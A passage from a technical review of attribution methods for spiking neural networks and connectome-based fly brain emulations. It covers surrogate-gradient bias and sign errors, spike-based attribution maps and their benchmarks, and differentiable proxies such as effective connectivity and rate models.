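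The size of the credit depends on the length of the time step. The sweep applies the slope at every step, so a neuron that stays just below threshold gets credit at each one. With the fly model's steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and ignoring any effect further downstream, the slopes for the 161-synapse connection add up to a prediction of about 3.5 extra spikes for one extra synapse, when the true number is one. If the steps are half as long, the prediction doubles to about 7, although the simulated neuron behaves almost identically.

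The height of the slope scales different scores by different factors. Doubling it doubles the credit that passes through one spiking neuron and multiplies by eight the credit that passes through three in a row. The height therefore affects how direct routes rank against indirect ones.

### Why training tolerates many choices

Neftci and colleagues reviewed networks trained with different surrogates and concluded that success did not depend crucially on the surrogate's details. Later work mostly agrees, within limits. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) compares three surrogate shapes and reports that a moderate steepness gave the fastest and most stable learning with each. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) states that most gradients vanish if the surrogate is too sharp, and that they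 no longer track how the loss changes if it is too flat.

Training can work with a rough gradient because later updates can correct a step that was somewhat wrong. Each update is small, and the next forward run uses the real threshold, so it computes the network's actual loss. After training, people judge the network by its accuracy, which they can measure without a gradient.

Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, proved a related result for networks whose connection strengths can take only a few values, so that training has to differentiate through rounding. Researchers had proposed at least 15 elaborate made-up slopes for this purpose. Schoenbauer and colleagues showed that replacing such a slope with a constant 1 leaves training almost unchanged, provided the learning rate is small and one adjusts it and the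 starting strengths to match. With the Adam optimiser, that adjustment is unnecessary. The choice of slope matters little because changing a strength affects the network only when its rounded value changes, and different slopes lead to nearly the same changes in rounded value. The proof covers rounded connection strengths, not all-or-none signals between neurons, so for spiking networks it is only an analogy.

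None of this helps attribution much. There the gradient is the final product, and no later step corrects it.

Suppose two silent neurons both connect to the output. Neuron A is 1 mV below threshold. Neuron B is 3 mV below, but a spike from B would move the output five times as much. With the fast sigmoid at β = 1, the score for a little extra drive is 0.25 for A and 5 × 0.0625 = 0.31 for B, so B ranks first. At β = 10, the scores are 0.0083 and 0.0052, so A ranks first. The exponential at β = 1 also puts A first, by 0.37 to 0.25. With the triangle, both score zero. A network trained with any of these slopes might well reach the same accuracy, but which neuron ranks higher depends on the slope.

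Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, measured both sides of this contrast. They took a spiking network with four layers of 64 neurons and computed its gradient with fast-sigmoid surrogates of different steepness. Then they compared the directions of the gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and 0 for unrelated lists. As the sweep went deeper into the network, the similarity between the shallow-slope gradients and the steepest one fell towards 0. Yet when they trained a spiking controller for a small drone to imitate another controller, the steepness hardly affected either the speed of learning or the final performance. (It mattered a good deal when the controller learned by trial and error, where the noisier gradients of shallow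 slopes helped it explore.)

Van den Berghe and colleagues used the steepest surrogate as a stand-in for the true gradient because the deeper layers don't have one. Their result therefore doesn't show which steepness is right. But if two attributions of the same network have a similarity near 0, they can't both be good explanations of it.

### What the surrogate estimates when neurons are noisy

The slope is less arbitrary if the neurons have escape noise. The first row of the table gives the sigmoid's slope at 1 mV below threshold as 0.20. If a neuron's noise has the same steepness, its chance of firing also rises at a rate of 0.20 per millivolt there. Gygax and Zenke show more generally that, for a single neuron, a surrogate that matches the slope of the neuron's own noise curve equals the true derivative of its average output.

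With several layers, the match is looser. Suppose a slightly stronger input raises a hidden neuron's chance of firing by 0.001. In only about one run in a thousand, the neuron fires when it otherwise wouldn't have, and everything downstream receives a whole extra spike. Stochastic automatic differentiation tracks these rare, large changes exactly. For each random event, it records the smooth part of the derivative, the rate at which a jump becomes more likely, and the value after the jump. Ordinary backpropagation can carry only one number, so the technique also has a smoothed version, which replaces the rare whole spike with a thousandth of a spike in every run. Gygax and Zenke prove that surrogate gradients in a deep noisy network match this smoothed stochastic derivative, again provided the surrogate slope matches the noise.

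The smoothed version is biased because a thousandth of a spike in every run needn't have the same average effect as one spike in a thousand runs. For example, suppose a downstream neuron with the same noise sits 3 mV below threshold, and a spike from the hidden neuron adds 6 mV. The downstream neuron fires with probability 4.7% without the spike and 95.3% with it, so raising the hidden neuron's chance of firing by 0.001 raises the downstream neuron's by 0.00091. The surrogate calculation instead uses the slope at the downstream neuron's voltage in each run. That voltage is 3 mV below threshold without the spike and 3 mV above with it, and the slope is 0.045 per mV in both cases, so the estimate is 0.001 × 6 × 0.045 = 0.00027. This is about 30% of the true effect, and averaging over more runs doesn't help because the error is the same in every run.

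If the connection had added only 0.5 mV, the estimate would have been off by less than a quarter in any run, and the direction of the error would have depended on whether the hidden neuron fired. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for a simpler relative of the surrogate gradient, used in simulations of many interacting individuals. The bias is modest when individual randomness averages out over the population, but it can be substantial when single discrete choices change the course of the simulation. In a brain emulation, surrogate scores should therefore be most trustworthy where many weak inputs add up and least trustworthy for the strongest connections, such as those in the fly model that can make a resting neuron fire with a single spike.

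### Networks without noise

People mostly use surrogate gradients on deterministic networks, in which the same input always produces the same spikes. The theory gives these networks less support because it averages over the varying runs of a noisy network, while a deterministic network behaves the same way every time. This was a minor problem in the case that Gygax and Zenke checked, a network with 128 hidden neurons, where the deterministic gradient pointed only slightly away from the average of 100 noisy ones.

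The steepness is a bigger problem. A neuron's curve becomes infinitely steep as its noise disappears, so the surrogate that matches a noiseless neuron would again have slopes that are zero or undefined. A usable gradient therefore requires a shallower slope than the theory prescribes. *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot, 2026) describes this mismatch in terms of temperature: the network runs at zero temperature, without random jitter, while the backward sweep uses the responses its units would have at a higher temperature.

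The fly model is a network of this kind, apart from the random spikes that stimulate it. A surrogate gradient computed on it would roughly describe how a noisier version of the model would respond, but nobody has measured that version's noise or simulated its spikes.

### A gradient with the wrong sign

An attribution that confuses excitation with suppression is worse than none, though one that only overstates a neuron's effect may still be useful. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) discusses the straight-through estimator, a predecessor of the surrogate gradient that treats the threshold as if it had a slope of 1 everywhere. The estimator has the right sign for a single layer, but this is not guaranteed with more layers.

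Gygax and Zenke give a small example in which the sign flips. Because a spiking network has no useful gradient to compare against, they used a smooth network with steep sigmoids and computed the surrogate with shallower ones. An input x drives a unit g, which drives two units h₁ and h₂, which drive the output y with opposite signs:

$$g=\sigma(\beta w x),\quad h_1=\sigma(\beta v_1 g),\quad h_2=\sigma(\beta v_2 g),\quad y=\sigma\big(\beta(u_1h_1+u_2h_2)\big)$$

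The settings are x = 1, w = 0, v₁ = 0.05, v₂ = 0.1, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1. The true steepness β is 100, and the surrogate's is 25. With w = 0, g is 0.5.

The derivative of y with respect to w is a product of several positive numbers and one factor that can have either sign:

$$u_1v_1\,s(v_1g)+u_2v_2\,s(v_2g),\qquad s(z)=\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)$$

With the true steepness of 100, s is 0.0701 for h₁ and 0.0066 for h₂, so the factor is

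$$0.05\times0.0701-0.1\times0.0066\approx+0.0028$$

With the surrogate steepness of 25, the two values are 0.2271 and 0.1731, and the factor becomes

$$0.05\times0.2271-0.1\times0.1731\approx-0.0060$$

The true network's behavior matches the first result. Raising w from 0 to 0.01 increases the output from about 0.001 to 0.08, whereas the surrogate gradient predicts a decrease.

The error comes from h₂, which suppresses the output. The connection from g to h₂ is twice as strong as the one to h₁, but h₂ is already 99% on, so it can hardly respond to further increases in g. The shallow surrogate slope doesn't reflect this saturation, so the suppressing route dominates the sum.

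A surrogate-based attribution would thus list g as suppressing the output when it promotes it. At w = 0 the input x has no effect because its connection has no strength, but at w = 0.001 its score also has the wrong sign. This arrangement, in which a neuron excites a target by one route and inhibits it by another, is common in brains. But Gygax and Zenke chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, so their example doesn't show how often signs flip in a large network.

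### Walking in a circle

A possible defence is that the surrogate gradient is the true gradient of some smoothed version of the network, though not of the real network. The attribution would then at least be a consistent account of a similar system. Neftci and colleagues suggested something like this in 2019. They described training as descending a "virtual surrogate loss", which they plotted by adding up the surrogate gradient along a straight line between the untrained and trained networks, then scaling the curve to match the real loss at both ends. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, still describes surrogate training as gradient descent on this loss.

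Slopes come from a real landscape only if adding them up along different routes between the same two points gives the same total. The height difference between two places on a landscape doesn't depend on the path, so the climbs and descents on any round trip cancel exactly. A curve along one line can't test this, because we can add up any list of slopes along a line and get a curve.

Gygax and Zenke took such a round trip with the small network above. They chose two random directions in the space of its connection strengths, moved the strengths around a circle in that plane, and added up the change in output that the gradient predicted at each step. The total was zero with the true gradient but not with surrogate gradients, even with finer steps. So these surrogate gradients are not the gradient of any function, smoothed or otherwise.

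The inconsistency arises because the backward pass combines slopes from one network with activity from another. At each unit, it takes the slope from the shallow curve but evaluates it at activity produced upstream by the steep curve, or by the hard threshold in a spiking network. No single network has both those slopes and that activity.

### What happens to integrated gradients

The main appeal of integrated gradients is completeness, which means that the attribution scores sum to the change in output. Completeness depends on the property that failed this test, because integrating a true gradient along a path gives the difference in the function's value between the path's ends. If the surrogate gradients are not the gradient of any function, the scores need not sum to the change in output.

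A toy example with two neurons shows what can go wrong. A hidden neuron fires if the first input, x₁, reaches 1. An output neuron fires if x₂, plus 1 if the hidden neuron fired, reaches 1.4. At the baseline both inputs are 0 and the output is 0. At the actual input x₁ is 2, x₂ is 1, and the output neuron fires, so the scores should sum to 1. As a surrogate, take a slope of 1 within half a unit of each threshold and 0 elsewhere. We can then add up the gradient along three different paths from the baseline to the input:

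| Path | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In a smooth network the individual scores may also depend on the path, but their sum is always the same. Here the sum ranges from 0.6 to 1.4. Users of integrated gradients normally treat a wrong sum as a sign of too few points along the path, but adding points won't correct the sum when the gradients come from a surrogate.

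Applying Gygax and Zenke's result to attribution is an inference, because they varied connection strengths around their circle, not inputs. The inference is fairly safe, since the same backward sweep computes derivatives for both. Sotero and colleagues have since confirmed half of it directly. They trained small spiking versions of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, to classify images, and computed integrated gradients for the pixels with a black image as the baseline. The sum of the scores differed from the actual change in output by a median of 24%.

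A version without spiking neurons did no better, at 27%, but it still had hard thresholds in its attention mechanism. Computing scores for the attention maps themselves removes those thresholds from the calculation and gives a cleaner comparison. The median error was then about 0.01% without spiking neurons and 6.5% with them. Sotero and colleagues tested only the straight path, so their figures don't measure how much the scores would vary between paths in a realistic network.

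Surrogate gradients also don't guarantee implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues define as the requirement that two networks get the same attributions if they always give the same output for the same input, even if they work differently inside. True gradients satisfy it automatically. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026), which presents software for surrogate gradients, warns of a problem when a program multiplies two functions. If each has its own surrogate, the gradient of the product can be zero where a single surrogate for the whole product gives a non-zero one. This can also happen with spikes. Suppose two neurons are silent and we want to explain whether they fire together. If the program multiplies their spikes, each neuron's surrogate slope is multiplied by the other's zero output, so neither gets any credit. If the program instead adds the spikes and checks whether the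 sum reaches 1.5, it detects the same events, but both neurons can get credit.

### Matching the surrogate to real neurons

The noise in real neurons provides a better defense of surrogate gradients than the virtual loss does. If the surrogate's slope should match the noise, then the right slope can be measured. Gygax and Zenke point out that recordings from real neurons can constrain the noise curve, and that their result reduces two arbitrary choices, of noise and of surrogate, to one. If an emulation had measured escape noise in every neuron, those measurements would determine the surrogate.

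Other researchers have built networks on the same principle. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) takes both a unit's response and its derivative from the same random fluctuations, so the derivative always matches the response. *Noisy group neurons with synchronous resetting for high-performance spiking neural networks* (2026) replaces single neurons with groups of noisy ones, whose combined output is graded and therefore closer to the smooth curve used in the backward sweep. Some mismatch remains because a finite group has a finite number of output levels.

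Most of the work needed to apply this reply to the fly emulations has not yet been done. The model by Shiu and colleagues has no escape noise. To add it, someone would have to obtain noise curves for many types of fly neuron, or assume one curve for all of them, which would make the choice arbitrary again. They would also have to adjust the curve to the length of the time step, because a neuron with ten thousand chances to fire each second needs a much lower probability of firing at each one than a neuron with fewer chances. The noise could also change what the emulation does. When Gygax and Zenke took a network trained without noise to recognise spoken digits and switched noise on, it performed badly, although a network trained with noise worked just as well without it. Nobody trained the fly model with noise either, so anyone who added noise would have to compare the model with the fly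 experiments again.

Even a perfect match would leave two of the problems. The surrogate would still underestimate or overestimate the effect of strong connections, because that bias arises even in noisy networks whose slopes match exactly. Completeness would probably fail too. Gygax and Zenke think it unlikely that another noise curve or slope would turn surrogate gradients into true ones. They write that getting true gradients would require starting from a smooth function and differentiating it, which amounts to working on a smoothed version of the problem.

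## Attribution maps tested on small spiking networks

Surrogate gradients don't guarantee attribution scores with the right sum or even the right sign. Researchers have tested whether maps made with them still pick out the inputs that matter. Most of the tests used small, layered image classifiers with one output neuron for each category. The work began between 2021 and 2023, and papers from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on some of the early tests.

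### Saliency and integrated gradients for spikes

Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023) of Intel Labs adapted both methods in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and another on DVS128 Gesture, a set of hand gestures filmed with an event camera, which emits spikes only when something moves. The first network classified 63% of validation examples correctly, and the second 81.4%.

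In the main experiments, each pixel of a photograph fired once, at a time step between 0 and 255 that depended on its brightness, which turned the photograph into spikes the network could process. The output to explain was the winning output neuron's spike count. One backward pass with a surrogate gradient scored every pixel at every time step, and summing each pixel's scores over time gave a two-dimensional map.

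To compute integrated gradients for a photograph, Bitar and colleagues faded the image in from black and converted each stage into spikes. They couldn't fade in a gesture recording because each spike is either present or absent, so they started from an empty recording and gradually added its time steps. Because the input changes in jumps along this path, the scores wouldn't necessarily sum to the change in output even if the gradients were exact.

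A saliency map for a CIFAR-10 image took about 0.026 seconds to compute, and integrated gradients with 50 points took 1.54 seconds. Two methods that only alter the input and observe the output took much longer: 13.3 seconds for RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and 49.8 seconds for LIME, which fits a simple model to the results of many alterations.

Bitar and colleagues judged the maps with deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels or spikes first and measures how quickly the network's accuracy falls. An insertion test starts from a blank input, adds the highest-scoring pixels or spikes first, and measures how quickly accuracy rises. On 600 photographs the network had classified correctly, inserting the top 5% of spikes, as ranked by integrated gradients, brought accuracy to around 50%. For gestures, deleting fewer than 5% of the possible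 spikes was enough to change the original answer, and inserting fewer than 5% was enough to restore it.

When the tests removed pixels instead of spikes, integrated gradients did best among the methods that use the network's internals, but didn't beat RISE or LIME. Integrated gradients also did better in every experiment when Bitar and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores. Reliable signs should have helped, because deleting a pixel that counts against the answer ought to raise the network's confidence. The improvement from ignoring signs is consistent with the sign errors that surrogate gradients can produce, but it is weak evidence because people often ignore signs in ordinary networks too.

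### Scores from spike timing alone

Two years earlier, Kim and Panda (2021) had proposed a method without gradients in *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*. Their Spike Activation Map (SAM) relies on the idea that spikes in quick succession are more likely to make the next neuron fire, because its voltage has less time to leak away between them. Each neuron gets a score at time t from its earlier spikes, at times t′:

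$$N(t) = \sum_{t'} e^{-\gamma\,(t-t')}$$

With γ = 0.5, a neuron that spiked one and two steps ago scores 0.97, and one that spiked ten and twenty steps ago scores 0.007. The heatmap value at each location is the sum of the scores of the neurons spiking there at time t.

The formula contains neither the connection strengths nor the output, so the map is the same whether someone asks why the network chose "lion" or why it rejected "lemon". Applied to a fly emulation, it would list neurons that had just fired in bursts, even those with no route to the motor neuron in question. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), which treats groups of neurons as the units of computation, points out that the formula also scores neurons one at a time.

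Kim and Panda checked SAM against heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a gradient method, applied to an ordinary network trained on the same images. They measured the disagreement at the time step where it was smallest. The maps often looked alike, and both highlighted the face in a photograph of a lion. But a method that outlined the main object in every photograph would also pass this test without revealing anything about the spiking network.

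SAM did badly in Bitar and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests. On spikes from CIFAR-10 images, it did worse than a random ordering, and reversing the sign of every score made it better than random. On gestures, the original scores did better than the reversed ones, so a user with a new network would not know whether a high score marks an important input or an unimportant one.

### Adding the connection strengths

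In *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023) introduced Temporal Spike Attribution, which keeps SAM's decaying traces and also uses the connection strengths.

1. Run the network and save all spikes and the voltages of the output neurons.
2. At a given time step, compute each neuron's trace N with the formula above, using the rate at which the neurons' voltages leak as γ.
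3. In each layer, multiply every neuron's trace by the strengths of its outgoing connections.
4. Multiply the resulting tables together, from the input layer to the output layer. Each route from an input to an output then contributes the product of the traces and strengths along it.
5. Multiply by the probability that the network gives each category at that moment, and repeat for the other time steps.

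This resembles the chain rule, with traces where the slopes would be.

Suppose two input neurons, A and B, connect to an output neuron with strengths of 0.4 and −0.6, and traces halve at every time step. A fired in this time step and the previous one, while B has been silent for a long time. A's trace is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so its score before the last step of the calculation is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. B's trace and score are zero, even though its silence matters because a spike from B would have inhibited the output.

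Nguyen and colleagues therefore made a second version in which every step without a spike adds a negative amount to the trace, divided by the number of neurons in the layer. B's trace becomes −½ × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = −1, and its score is −1 × −0.6 = 0.6. A's trace falls to 1.25 and its score to 0.5, so the silent neuron B now scores higher than A, which fires. But the divisor is only a rough approximation. Adding eight neurons to the layer would lower B's score to 0.12 and raise A's to 0.58, even if the new neurons had no connection to the output.

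They tested both versions on two tasks. In an artificial one, the network reported which of two sensors were on. In the other, it inferred what people were doing at home, such as sleeping or having breakfast, from sensors on beds, cupboards and other fixtures. To evaluate each version, they swapped spikes and gaps in stretches of the input, starting with the highest-scoring. The table shows the area under the resulting accuracy curve, where lower is better.

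| Task | Layers | With absent spikes | Spikes only | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 1 | 0.115 | 0.404 | 0.628 |
| Artificial | 3 | 0.520 | 0.813 | 0.822 |
| Home | 1 | 0.006 | 0.086 | 0.329 |
| Home | 3 | 0.154 | 0.505 | 0.377 |

Counting absent spikes helped in every case. This was almost inevitable on the artificial task, because three of its four categories are defined partly by a silent sensor. When absent spikes were not counted, adding the connection strengths gave no clear advantage over SAM in the deeper networks.

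In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues shuffled all the input that had a score of exactly zero and checked whether the network's answers stayed the same. The version with absent spikes achieved between 0.96 and 1 on this test. This result is less impressive than it looks because that version gives a nonzero score to nearly every moment of every input, which left very little to shuffle.

All the versions worked less well on deeper networks, and Nguyen and colleagues noticed scores that alternated between positive and negative. The treatment of absent spikes can produce wrong signs by itself. Suppose a silent input excites a silent hidden neuron, which excites the output. Both traces are negative, so their product is positive, and the input's silence is scored as promoting the output when it actually reduced the output's excitation.

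### Finding the units behind a decision

A map of the input leaves out the neurons in between, which are the main interest in an emulation. De Laet, Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues looked for those in *SVEBI* (2025). Their units were filters, groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image. They ran the training images through the network, averaged each filter's spikes over time, and used regression to predict the network's answers from the averages. For each category, they chose weights w to minimise

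$$\sum_i \Big(\ell_i - \sum_f w_f\, x_{fi}\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_f |w_f| \le \mu$$

where x is the activity of filter f on image i, and ℓ is 1 if the network put the image in that category and 0 otherwise. The limit μ forces most weights to zero, which leaves a short list of filters.

Regression finds only correlations, so De Laet and colleagues then silenced the listed filters. Accuracy fell substantially further than when they silenced the same number of random filters, for every μ from 1 to 50 and in both networks. The larger network recognised 50 kinds of animal with 89.8% accuracy. Of its listed filters, 318 were in the last of its 16 convolutional layers, so random filters from that layer would have made a stricter comparison.

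SVEBI also makes heatmaps by adding up the activity of the listed filters. In the insertion test on the animal photographs, where higher is better, these heatmaps scored 0.76, against 0.36 for the Intel version of integrated gradients and 0.28 for its saliency maps. In the deletion test, where lower is better, integrated gradients scored best at 0.13, against 0.20 for SVEBI and 0.21 for saliency.

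### What deletion tests reward

The insertion and deletion tests disagree partly because they favour differently shaped maps. De Laet and colleagues suggest that gradient maps pick out scattered pixels, and that inserting these pixels gives the network little to recognise, while deleting them damages the image in many places. SVEBI's maps are smooth, so the insertion test adds whole recognisable patches.

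The value that replaces a deleted pixel also matters. A black square still carries information. In the Intel study's encoding, for example, a black pixel produces a spike at the earliest time step. A network trained on ordinary photographs may never have seen a black square, so its reaction to one may be a poor guide to how it handles real images.

Sotero and colleagues measured this effect in their spiking Transformers with six tests, which deleted or inserted patches and filled in missing ones with black, blurred or grey patches. One of the methods they compared estimates Shapley values by adding patches in random orders and averaging the resulting changes. This method also has to fill in missing patches, and it ranked first on every test that used the same fill as it did. When it used blurred or grey patches, it ranked only fifth to eighth out of ten on the tests that used black ones.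 Its maps made with black patches and those made with blurred patches had a mean rank correlation of 0.31. A method may therefore score well on a deletion test only because it fills in missing patches the same way the test does.

The paper's own method, thermal integration, avoids blank patches. It first makes the neurons and attention links of every patch switch on at random, at the average rates they had in the real run. Then it removes the randomness in stages, one patch at a time, and credits each change in output to the patch it has just restored. The method uses no gradients, and its scores sum exactly to the total change in output. It ranked second or fourth in each of the six tests, while integrated gradients on pixels had an average rank of 6.6. However, it needed 13,328 runs per image, and maps from two halves of the samples correlated at only 0.63.

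Its starting point is attractive for an emulation because neurons firing at random at their usual rates disturb their targets less than neurons that suddenly stop firing. But Sotero and colleagues tested it only on small image classifiers.

### Checking scores against known answers

An attribution map can be tested without deleting anything, because an input with no route to the output should score zero. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) applies this test to small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Their connection strengths were limited to 0 and 1 or to −1, 0 and 1, so some pixels had no working connection to the hidden layer. SHAP, a popular tool that estimates Shapley values by sampling, still marked many of these pixels as relevant. On average, they made up 47% of the pixels it selected. Taking a million samples instead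 of ten thousand reduced the share from 57% to 37%.

Kar and colleagues instead translated each network into logical formulas and had a solver look for a set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer, with no pixel that could be dropped. Such a set can't contain a disconnected pixel. For networks with 8 to 32 hidden neurons and connection strengths of 0 and 1, the first version took between 6 and 11 hours per explanation, and a faster one took 3 to 8 minutes. The neurons also had no leak, which made the translation easier. The method is therefore far from usable on a fly brain, but it takes little computation to check whether an attribution map gives a score to something that couldn't have affected the output. In the fly model, for example, any other neuron's spike that comes before the output spike by less than the 1.8-millisecond transmission delay must get a score of zero.

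### Searching for a neuron's preferred stimulus

To learn what an important neuron in an ordinary network responds to, researchers follow the gradient to an image that excites it as much as possible. Living neurons have no gradient to follow, so *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) combined an image generator with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the images that excite the neuron most. Earlier experiments with this method, XDream, had produced strong stimuli for neurons in the macaque visual cortex.

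Pospelov, Chertkov and colleagues (2024) applied activation maximization, the search for inputs that most excite a neuron, to spiking networks in *Fast gradient-free activation maximization for neurons in spiking neural networks*. Their generator turns 128 numbers, each with 64 possible settings, into an image. The program shows the image to the network, counts the neuron's spikes, and uses the count to choose the next settings. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the search builds a compressed approximation of which settings work well and samples from it. The search was 3 to 5 times faster than the best standard optimiser they tested and found images that excited the neurons as much or 10–20% more.

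One study searched for the preferred images of 576 neurons in a network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 86% accuracy. Three variants of the search often arrived at similar images, which suggests that the images reflect the neurons and not just the search. In some middle layers, up to 40% of the neurons had a preferred image that the network confidently assigned to one category.

This method should transfer to an emulation fairly easily, because it only requires varying the inputs and counting spikes. For the fly, the inputs could be the firing rates of groups of sensory neurons. But finding the stimulus that a neuron responds to most strongly doesn't show whether the neuron contributed to a particular output, which is what attribution is meant to show.

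### From classifiers to brains

The other methods depend more on the classifiers' structure. Temporal Spike Attribution multiplies one table of connections per layer, but a brain has loops instead of a fixed sequence of layers. A signal can go round a loop any number of times, so the user would have to set a limit on the length of the routes counted. SVEBI needs many labelled examples of each output. A classifier's output is also just one category from a short list, while an emulation's motor neurons can fire in many combinations, and the timing of their spikes may matter.

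Rarely active neurons pose a further problem for surrogate gradients. *Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) tested gradient scores by pruning, or removing the lowest-scoring parts of a network and checking whether it still works. This tests scores for internal parts without altering the input. All four gradient-based methods performed poorly, even when they removed only 10% of the parts, and the paper treats random removal as the more useful baseline. It attributes the poor results to neurons in the deep layers, many of which fired on fewer than 5% of the examples. Their surrogate gradients were close to zero no matter how important they were when they fired. The fly emulations would probably have the same problem, because most of their neurons are silent.

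## Differentiable proxies of a simulated brain

Surrogate gradients keep the spiking simulation but replace its missing derivatives with artificial ones. A differentiable proxy is instead a separate, smooth model built or fitted to imitate the simulation, and its derivatives are exact. Saliency maps and integrated gradients work on the proxy as they do on an image network, with correct signs and scores that sum correctly. Whether they also describe the emulation depends on how faithfully the proxy imitates it.

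Proxies differ in how much of the original they keep. The most literal take every connection from the wiring diagram and fit no parameters. Others keep the wiring but learn cell properties, connection strengths, or both. The loosest learn only how neurons respond to stimuli and contain no wiring.

### Multiplying the wiring diagram

The simplest proxy treats the brain as a linear system. Suppose neuron A supplies 40% of neuron B's input, and B supplies 60% of neuron C's. Connectome Interpreter's *Effective connectivity calculation* multiplies the two fractions, so A's contribution to C is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If a table W holds all these fractions, with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver, then multiplying W by itself gives the contribution of every neuron to every other neuron two steps away:

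$$(W^2)_{AC} = \sum_B W_{AB}\,W_{BC}$$

The sum runs over all the neurons that could lie between A and C. Multiplying by W again gives the contributions over three steps, and so on.

Inhibition needs signs. Connectome Interpreter's *Excitatory/Inhibitory "effective connectivity"* counts two inhibitory steps as excitation, because inhibiting an inhibitory neuron releases its target. A route of n steps can combine excitation and inhibition in 2ⁿ ways, so the software doesn't list them. It splits W into an excitatory part E and an inhibitory part I, and updates two running totals at each step:

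$$E_{n+1} = E_n E + I_n I, \qquad I_{n+1} = E_n I + I_n E$$

Suppose A also supplies half the input of an inhibitory neuron D, which supplies the other 40% of C's input. A's effective excitation of C is then 0.24 and its effective inhibition is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so its net effect is 0.04.

Connectome Interpreter points out that in a linear system, the gradient of C with respect to A is this signed total. Effective connectivity is therefore a fixed saliency map, in which A gets the same score whether the fly is tasting sugar, something bitter or nothing. This is a serious limitation for the fly emulation of Shiu and colleagues, which is mostly silent. If A inhibits B, B inhibits C, and B is already silent, then A has no effect on C, but the linear map still gives A a positive score.

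Multiplying scores along a route also makes distant neurons always seem unimportant, since five steps of 0.1 each give 0.00001. The software can take the nth root of an n-step score, which turns a two-step score of 0.24 into 0.49. But long routes then tend to score higher than short ones, because the software adds up many parallel routes before taking the root.

Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, also use a linear model, but propose to estimate its connection strengths by perturbing individual neurons. They use the wiring diagram to guide the fit, since it shows which neurons can affect each other, but not how strongly.

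### Smooth rate models

A more realistic proxy gives each neuron a response curve. In Connectome Interpreter's *A rate model of the connectome*, every neuron has an activity r between 0 (silent) and 1 (as active as it can be), and signals cross one synapse per time step:

$$u_i = I_i + \beta_i \sum_j w_{ji}\,r_j(t), \qquad r_i(t+1) = \Big(1-\frac{1}{\tau}\Big)\,r_i(t) + \frac{\tanh(\max(0,\,u_i))}{\tau}$$

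Here u is the neuron's total input, and the signed weights w come from the wiring diagram. β is the neuron's excitability, I is its baseline drive, and τ sets how much of its activity carries over to the next step. A negative total counts as zero, and the tanh curve levels off at 1.

The chain from A to B to C shows when this model's gradient departs from the linear map. Take β = 5, no baseline drive and no carry-over:

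| Activity of A | Activity of C | Gradient of C with respect to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 5.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 4.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

A linear map with the same excitability would give 5 × 0.4 × 5 × 0.6 = 6 in every row. The gradient matches this value while activity is low, then almost vanishes as B and C saturate, even though A alone drives C. Integrated gradients solve this problem. With a silent A as the baseline, they give a fully active A a score of 0.99, which is the whole change in C.

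Thresholds can still block the gradient. If a fully active neuron inhibits B with a weight of −0.5, B's total input is negative whatever A does, and A's gradient is zero. That is correct, because A has no effect in this situation, but it means many neurons in a smooth model of a mostly silent brain will have no gradient.

Connectome Interpreter also uses gradients to find stimuli that activate a chosen neuron, because 500 sensory neurons that are each on or off allow 2⁵⁰⁰ possible stimuli, far too many to try. Its *Activation maximisation* method rewards activity in the chosen neuron and penalises activity everywhere else. This produces a stimulus and a small circuit that carries the signal to that neuron. Anyone with a spiking emulation of the same wiring could then check whether the stimulus works there too.

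A differentiable rate model may not match the spiking model it approximates, because it discards the timing of spikes. In the spiking fly model, a single spike through a connection of 162 synapses makes a resting neuron fire, so if the sender fires ten times a second, the receiver does too. If the input comes instead from 162 separate neurons, each with one synapse and firing at random ten times a second, the receiver's average input is the same. But by the model's equations, its voltage stays about 2.2 mV above rest, with fluctuations of about 0.25 mV. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so the neuron stays silent. A response curve that depends only on average input therefore can't be right in both cases.

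### Fixed wiring with trained cells

Rate models with default settings treat all neurons alike, although real neurons differ. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, kept the wiring fixed and used training to find the missing cell properties. Their model covers the motion pathways of the fly's optic lobe, with 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. Each neuron has a leaky voltage, as an LIF neuron does, but instead of spiking it sends a graded signal proportional to its voltage above a threshold. Many neurons early in the fly's visual system also send graded signals rather than spikes.

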